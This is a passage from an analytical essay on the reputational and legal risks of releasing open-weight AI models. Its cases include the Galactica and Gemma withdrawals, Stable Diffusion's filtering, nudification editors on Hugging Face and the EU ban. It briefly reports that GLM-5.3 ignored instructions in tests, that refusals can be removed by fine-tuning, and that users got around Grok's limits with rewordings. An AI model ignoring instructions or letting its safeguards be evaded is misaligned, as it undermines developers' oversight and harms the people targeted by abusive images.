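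Anthropic sells models that compete with GLM-5.3, and in the same report it defended its decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview to trusted partners. Its comparison also favours closed models, whose filters users cannot remove. The bypass rates are some indication of how easily an unskilled person could misuse GLM-5.3, but they are of little use for judging the risk from skilled attackers, who could remove its refusals by fine-tuning.

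Testers that don't develop a competing model confirmed that GLM-5.3 was good at hacking. On September 17, CAISI had already called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In October, the security company Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed three of 13 complex simulated attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. GLM-5.3 also repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The next day, Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation that found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good at developing attack code as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Anthropic's finding about how easily people could bypass the model's safeguards had less independent support.

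Z.ai does not appear to have replied publicly to Anthropic's report, and it may not have needed to. 证券时报, a leading Chinese financial newspaper, ran the headline *Anthropic报告点名智谱GLM-5.3 称其网络安全能力增强*, which says that Anthropic singled out GLM-5.3 and described its cybersecurity abilities as stronger. Readers who saw only the headline could mistake a rival's criticism for praise.

None of these testers measured whether people stopped using GLM-5.3. The delay to GLM-5.5 is not evidence that they did, since people familiar with Z.ai's plans blamed the delay partly on American measures against distillation. Z.ai's shares trade daily, so researchers could look for an effect by comparing its share price with those of other Chinese AI companies after the reports of July 8, September 17 and September 29.

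### Which audiences reward a safety-tested release

Safety researchers are the only audience that has clearly rewarded developers for testing. Specialists with no product to sell publicly credited both OpenAI and Z.ai for their tests. Few of these researchers are customers, but they advise governments, and some are potential recruits. They also remember broken promises, and may admire a developer's tests while opposing the release.

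Hobbyists mostly reward developers for releasing a model at all, and for making it convenient to use and unlikely to refuse requests. A developer that wants their approval has little reason to publish safety tests, though it probably loses nothing by publishing them if the model remains pleasant to use.

How companies weigh safety when choosing a model is harder to judge. They have a financial reason to want models that resist hijacking and do not embarrass them, but in the best-documented examples, security specialists chose a model because it would help with work that other models refused. A developer might therefore gain more from businesses by publishing hijacking tests than by publishing refusal rates for questions about weapons.

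Officials take safety results seriously enough to produce their own, but there is little sign that they treat developers better for publishing theirs. CAISI's published evaluations of open-weight models have focused on Chinese developers because the government told it to study them. Its report on GLM-5.2 noted that Z.ai had not published safety results, but CAISI did not penalize the company for this. That could change if officials required developers to publish test results before receiving government contracts or permission to release a model.

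## How objectionable outputs affect the decision to release

Publishing a model can win its developer admirers, but it also lets strangers embarrass the company by getting objectionable outputs from the model. These are text, images or actions that harm or offend people and that they may blame on the developer, such as a false accusation, a sexual image of a real person or instructions for a crime. The biological and hacking risks that OpenAI and Thinking Machines tested for mostly involve skilled attackers, but anyone can get an objectionable output by typing an ordinary question.

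### Galactica and Gemma

In November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a family of language models for scientific work, and a website where anyone could try them. Meta said Galactica could summarise papers, solve mathematical problems and write encyclopedia articles. Experts soon found that it produced biased and false text, according to Computing's *Meta pulls Galactica language model three days after launch*. Meta shut down the website but left the model's code publicly available, and its chief AI scientist complained about the public's reaction, The Conversation reported.

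Critics blamed Meta, which had both made Galactica and run its website. *Galactica's dis-assemblage* (Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and Goujon, 2025) attributes the withdrawal to the models' strong tendency to invent things or their disappointing performance. ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched about two weeks later, also invented things but became very popular. People may have judged Galactica more harshly because Meta had presented it as a source of scientific knowledge. Meta nevertheless began releasing its open-weight Llama models the following year.

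Google had a similar experience in 2025, when Senator Marsha Blackburn accused it of defamation over an output from Gemma. When asked whether Blackburn had been accused of rape, the model invented an accusation and produced links to fake news articles, according to *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (Senator Blackburn's office, 2025). Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where programmers try out its models, but kept it available through an API. *Google's AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (Android Authority, 2025) reports that the company said it had not meant Gemma for consumers with factual questions.

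Blackburn rejected Google's arguments that all language models make such errors and that taking Gemma off AI Studio had reduced the risk enough. People who had already downloaded Gemma could keep using it, and Google later released Gemma 4.

Both companies withdrew a website but left the model available elsewhere. Withdrawing the website makes sense for protecting a company's reputation, because a journalist or a senator's assistant can try a website in seconds but may not know how to run a downloaded model. It does much less to protect someone defamed by a downloaded copy.

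### Stable Diffusion 2.0

Stability AI faced criticism over sexual images and pictures of celebrities that people made with early versions of Stable Diffusion, its open-weight image generator. Version 2.0, released in November 2022, made both harder to produce. Fortune (2022) reported that the company had removed sexual images from the training data. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, argued that an open model could not include both sexual images and images of children. An image generator can combine subjects that appear separately in its training data, so a model trained on both could produce sexual images of children even if its training data contained none.

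Many users were angry about the change. One complained of "censorship" and wrote that the company was abandoning its original values, according to Artnet News. A moderator of Unstable Diffusion, an online group, told The Decoder that AI tools should restrict artists no more than a brush does. In *NSFW Filtering*, on Hugging Face, a user called R2P2 urged people who made adult art to stay with version 1.5, which anyone who had already downloaded it could do.

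Some users were also angry that they could no longer imitate particular artists by typing their names, and many assumed that Stability AI had removed those artists' work. Mostaque said that this change came from the way the new version processed text, so the protests are an imprecise measure of how much filtering out sexual images hurt the company.

Stability AI partly gave way in December 2022, when it released version 2.1 with a looser filter that removed fewer harmless pictures of people. R2P2 still considered that version "ruined".

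Mostaque also told critics that they could fine-tune the model on sexual images themselves. Stability AI could therefore publish a cleaner model without preventing people from making what they wanted, and anyone who added the missing material would share responsibility for the results. For the same reason, the filter gave little protection against a determined user.

### WizardLM-2

Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 before anyone had shown that it produced objectionable text. Researchers in the company's Beijing group published the model in April 2024 and deleted it a few hours later because they had "accidentally missed" a required toxicity test, 404 Media reported. Such tests check how readily a model produces hateful or abusive text. Microsoft also required its Deployment Safety Board to approve any model before publication, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published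 by Beijing-Based Researchers*.

By then, several people had downloaded WizardLM-2 and uploaded copies to GitHub and Hugging Face. OctoAI, a model-hosting company, had already put the model online and later published its own toxicity results. OctoAI labelled it "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", after the Mistral model that Microsoft had adapted, so a user who saw an offensive answer might not have known that Microsoft was involved. DeepInfra, another hosting company, instead offers the smaller version under Microsoft's name and logo in its catalogue entry *WizardLM-2-7B*.

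People kept using the model after Microsoft deleted it, and the deletion drew attention to the missing toxicity test. Microsoft could have left the model online, run the test and published the results, but if the results had been bad, it would have been distributing a model it knew to be toxic.

### Image editors on Hugging Face

In July 2026 the European nonprofit AI Forensics tested popular image editors on Hugging Face Spaces, a service that lets people run models in a web browser. Its *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) reports that seven of the nine most prominent editors undressed a woman in an AI-generated picture in response to a simple request, with no attempt to trick the models. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests, according to Stan's *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (2026).

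AI Forensics also set up its own image editor, which recorded requests but produced no images. It received 1,081 submissions within a week, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (2026). The researchers had not labelled the editor as an adult tool, but 73% of the submissions were sexual, and 83% of the sexual requests sought to undress or otherwise sexualise someone. Women were the targets of 95%, and 6.7% targeted a minor. Some people may have repeated a request when no image appeared, so the figures describe submissions rather than users.

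Hugging Face prohibits sexual images of people without their consent, but only 3% of the Spaces that AI Forensics audited showed any sign of checking the images they produced. Loupia (2026) reports in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and Pharos, a French police service for reporting illegal content online. In August, AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically found Spaces capable of producing such images, to show that Hugging Face could do the same.

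The criticism fell mainly on Hugging Face. Engadget, Stan and Loupia all named it in their headlines and did not name the companies that had trained the models. The title of an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026), did the same, which could lead readers to think that Hugging Face had made the models. There is good reason to hold the host responsible, because it can add a filter to its service and the developers cannot. But the developers' training choices also affected which requests the models refused.

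### When blame reaches the original developer

Many of the worst images come from modified copies of open-weight models. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) examined how people use the model-sharing sites Hugging Face and Civitai to distribute versions of the Stable Diffusion and Flux image generators that can imitate real people. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models on Hugging Face explicitly designed to make pornographic images of female celebrities. This article's title also focuses on the host.

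People who modify a model may also try to pass responsibility to its users. QuixiAI's *WizardLM 30B Uncensored* is an altered version of an earlier WizardLM model, trained on data with refusals and moralising removed. Its model card warns users that they are responsible for anything they do with it. But the model kept the WizardLM name, so some people could still associate its outputs with the original developers.

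| How people used the model | Example | Did blame reach the original developer? |
|---|---|---|
| On the developer's own website | Galactica and Gemma | Yes, because the developer made and ran the model |
| As a downloaded, unmodified copy | Early versions of Stable Diffusion | Yes, and it led Stability AI to change the next version |
| Through another company's service | Image editors on Hugging Face | Mostly no, because critics focused on the host |
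| As a modified copy | Celebrity image generators | Sometimes, but the host and the modifier were easier targets |

WizardLM-2 does not fit in the table, because Microsoft's embarrassment came from skipping a test and not from anything the model produced.

These cases suggest that a developer takes most of the blame when it runs the service itself, although Stability AI was also blamed for what people made with downloaded models. A company that publishes weights without hosting the model might therefore avoid some scandals, but it would give up the income and user information that a hosted service brings.

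A few famous cases cannot show how often this happens. Journalists are more likely to cover a false accusation against a senator than one against a private person, and more likely to write about Google than about a small developer. Many harmful outputs probably never become public, and when one does, it may be impossible to tell which model produced it.

### Estimating the expected loss

A developer can estimate its loss from objectionable outputs by multiplying four numbers:

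Expected loss = uses × rate of objectionable outputs × chance that people blame the developer × cost per blamed case

Suppose people use a model a billion times, one use in a million produces an objectionable output, and people blame the developer for one such output in a hundred. The model produces 1,000 objectionable outputs, and the developer gets the blame for ten. If each blamed case costs the developer $1 million in lost sales, legal fees and staff time, the expected loss is $10 million. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a real model.

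Open release usually means a model is used more, because people can run it for free and the developer cannot stop them. It probably also raises the rate of objectionable outputs, because users can remove the model's refusals and run it without filters. But it may make people less likely to blame the developer, since they can blame a user, a host or whoever modified the model.

Suppose open release triples the number of uses, makes objectionable outputs ten times as common, and cuts the chance of blame to one in a thousand.

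| | Before | After open release |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1 billion | 3 billion |
| Rate of objectionable outputs | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Objectionable outputs | 1,000 | 30,000 |
| Chance of blame | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Blamed cases | 10 | 30 |

There are thirty times as many objectionable outputs, but the developer is blamed only three times as often. If the chance of blame for each output fell to one in 3,000, the developer would be blamed no more often than before. A developer that cared only about its reputation would then see no reason to hold the model back, even though many more people would suffer.

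How much each blamed case hurts the developer is harder to predict when the model is open. People may forgive a developer that had no control over a copy, or they may be angrier because it knew it would have none. An open developer also cannot end the scandal by fixing the model. If a fault leads to ten blamed cases a year, a closed developer that fixes it within a month will have about one. If an open developer has ten in the first year and the number halves every year as people move to newer models, it will have about twenty in total.

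The rate of objectionable outputs also depends on what a model does. One in a million may be reasonable for a model that writes computer code, but about 61% of submissions to AI Forensics' image editor asked it to undress or sexualise someone. If even a small share of an image model's users made such requests and the model complied, a billion uses would produce millions of objectionable images.

A single case can also do far more harm than the average. Nine private complaints might barely harm a company, while the tenth, from a senator, leads to a hearing and a lawsuit. Google can survive an unusually bad case, but a startup might not, so a small company could sensibly be more cautious than its expected loss alone would justify. One scandal can also lead journalists to look for more, which makes the next objectionable output more likely to become public.

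### Ways to reduce the risk

Filtering training data is harder to undo than training a model to refuse, but Stability AI's experience shows its drawbacks. A filter strict enough to catch most sexual images will also remove harmless ones, which can make the model worse at drawing people. Users who dislike the result can keep using an older version or fine-tune the new one. Once an unfiltered model is available, filtering its successor does more to protect the developer's reputation than to protect potential victims.

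Filtering training data works less well against false accusations. Gemma could generate a false story about Blackburn without being trained on one, so removing defamatory articles might not have helped.

Stronger refusals are cheaper, and they reduce harm from people who use a model as shipped. But skilled users can remove them, and honest users find them annoying, as complaints about gpt-oss showed. Suppose stricter refusals prevent 90% of the 1,000 objectionable outputs in the first example, but also block one harmless request in a thousand. The developer avoids blame in nine cases and disappoints users about a million times. If each disappointment costs the company $1 in lost goodwill, the stricter refusals are worthwhile only if each case of blame would cost it more than about $111,000. These numbers are also illustrative, but they show why a developer could reasonably accept some scandals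 rather than refuse every doubtful request.

Licence terms can forbid sexual images of real people, defamation and other abuses. They are easy to write and let the developer say that an abuser broke the rules. Freshfields, a law firm, reports that the European Commission expects companies that provide AI systems to prohibit illegal uses in their terms. But such terms are hard to enforce on downloaded copies, and an anonymous harasser is unlikely to read them.

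A developer can also release only a smaller model or a text-only one. In 2024 Meta released a text-only version of Chameleon, which had generated both text and images in Meta's research. Within about a month, outside researchers had fine-tuned it to generate images again. A text-only model can still produce false accusations, as Gemma did, and a smaller model may be even more likely to do so because it stores fewer facts.

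Withholding the weights is the safest course, but it sacrifices every benefit of an open release and still leaves some risk, because the developer becomes solely responsible for everything its own service produces. Stan mentions that users of Grok, a closed service from Elon Musk's AI company, found wordings that got around its limits on sexual images. A closed developer can respond to such failures by changing its filters.

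Better internal checks can also help a developer avoid some trouble. Microsoft might not have had to try to withdraw WizardLM-2 if a system had blocked the upload of any model without a recorded test result.

### The European ban on nudification

The European Union banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or that make child sexual abuse material, from December 2, 2026. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. The maximum is whichever amount is higher for large companies, and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €700 million, and a startup with a turnover of €5 million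 up to €350,000.

The law, European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does not ban every system that could make such images. It bans a company from offering a system if making them is the system's purpose. It also bans offering a system when all of the following are true:

- The system's design, training or abilities make such images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".
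- Users can produce them without "significant technical modification".
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent them and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

A person or company that uses an AI system breaks the ban only by using it for the purpose of making the prohibited material.

It is not yet clear how the ban applies to a developer that only publishes weights. The ban covers AI "systems", and the AI Act treats a model as one part of a system, because a system also needs something like a user interface. A developer could argue that whoever builds an app around the weights is the one offering a system. But the law's introduction mentions "open-source releases" when discussing what a provider should do about misuse, so legislators evidently expected the ban to cover some open releases. The Commission is accepting comments on its draft guidelines until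 January 8, 2027.

The ban also applies to systems released under an open-source licence. The AI Act exempts free and open-source systems from some of its rules but not from its prohibitions, as the law firm Paul, Weiss points out.

Even if the ban covers a set of weights, the developer's position will depend on how much work a user has to do to produce the images. If a plain request is enough, as it was for seven of the nine editors that AI Forensics tested, the images are easy to foresee and reproduce. If the user must first fine-tune the model on pornography, the developer can argue that this is a significant technical modification. Courts may have to decide the cases in between, such as switching off a filter or running someone else's short fine-tuning program. The ban would much more clearly cover a person who fine-tunes a model specifically to undress people and offers it as an app.

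The law's list of possible safeguards includes cleaning training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its outputs and detecting abuse. A developer of open weights can do the first two before release, but it cannot detect abuse on other people's computers. The law partly accounts for this by calling only for corrections that are reasonable given how the developer released the system. It therefore gives more weight to what the developer does before release, while it still controls the model.

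The ban gives developers of image models a stronger reason to filter their training data than bad publicity did in 2022. It covers only intimate and sexual material, so it doesn't apply to false text of the kind Gemma produced. Other European rules are looser. Under the EU's code of practice, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models should consider the risk of non-consensual sexual images, but have to assess and reduce only some of the risks they consider, according to Tech Policy Press.

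The Commission questioned distributors first. On the day the ban took effect, it asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they were preventing the spread of nudification apps. It made these requests under a separate law on online platforms, and its announcement did not mention open-weight models.

Some researchers want the authorities to go further. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them, including 46 women, to deepfake pornography. The search found manipulated images of eight members, all women. For 22 members, it found pages combining their photographs or biographies with links to AI tools. The researchers recommend that the EU enforce the ban against the misuse of open-weight models and require hosts, app stores and payment companies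 to prevent abuse. These requirements would reach many people who profit from modified models, but would not make the original developer responsible for every copy.

### Liability in the United States

American law focuses more on the people who share images and the platforms that carry them. Shultz and colleagues note that platforms must, within 48 hours, remove AI-generated intimate images of people who did not consent. This rule has little effect on a developer that only publishes weights, since it carries no images.

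Proposals to change liability law differ in whom they would hold responsible. The White House's earlier idea would have made American hosts of Chinese models, rather than the models' developers, liable for security breaches. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue the developers of AI systems under rules like those for defective products. It would also allow claims against a company that substantially modifies a system before using it.

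Under a law like this, someone who removed a model's safeguards would be an obvious defendant. But that person might be anonymous or have no money, so victims would have a reason to sue the original developer too. They could argue that it was unreasonable to publish a model whose safeguards anyone could remove in minutes. The developer could reply that no known method prevents this, but a court might conclude that the developer should therefore have kept the weights closed.

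Defamation law already allows some claims. The activist Robby Starbuck, whom Gemma had also falsely linked to child abuse, has sued Google, and Outlook Business' *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio* says the case has increased legal scrutiny of false statements by AI. A plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant communicated a false statement to someone else, which is easier when the statement came from Google's own computers than when a user generated it at home with downloaded weights. A ruling against Google over its hosted models might therefore lead developers to close their public websites but keep publishing weights.
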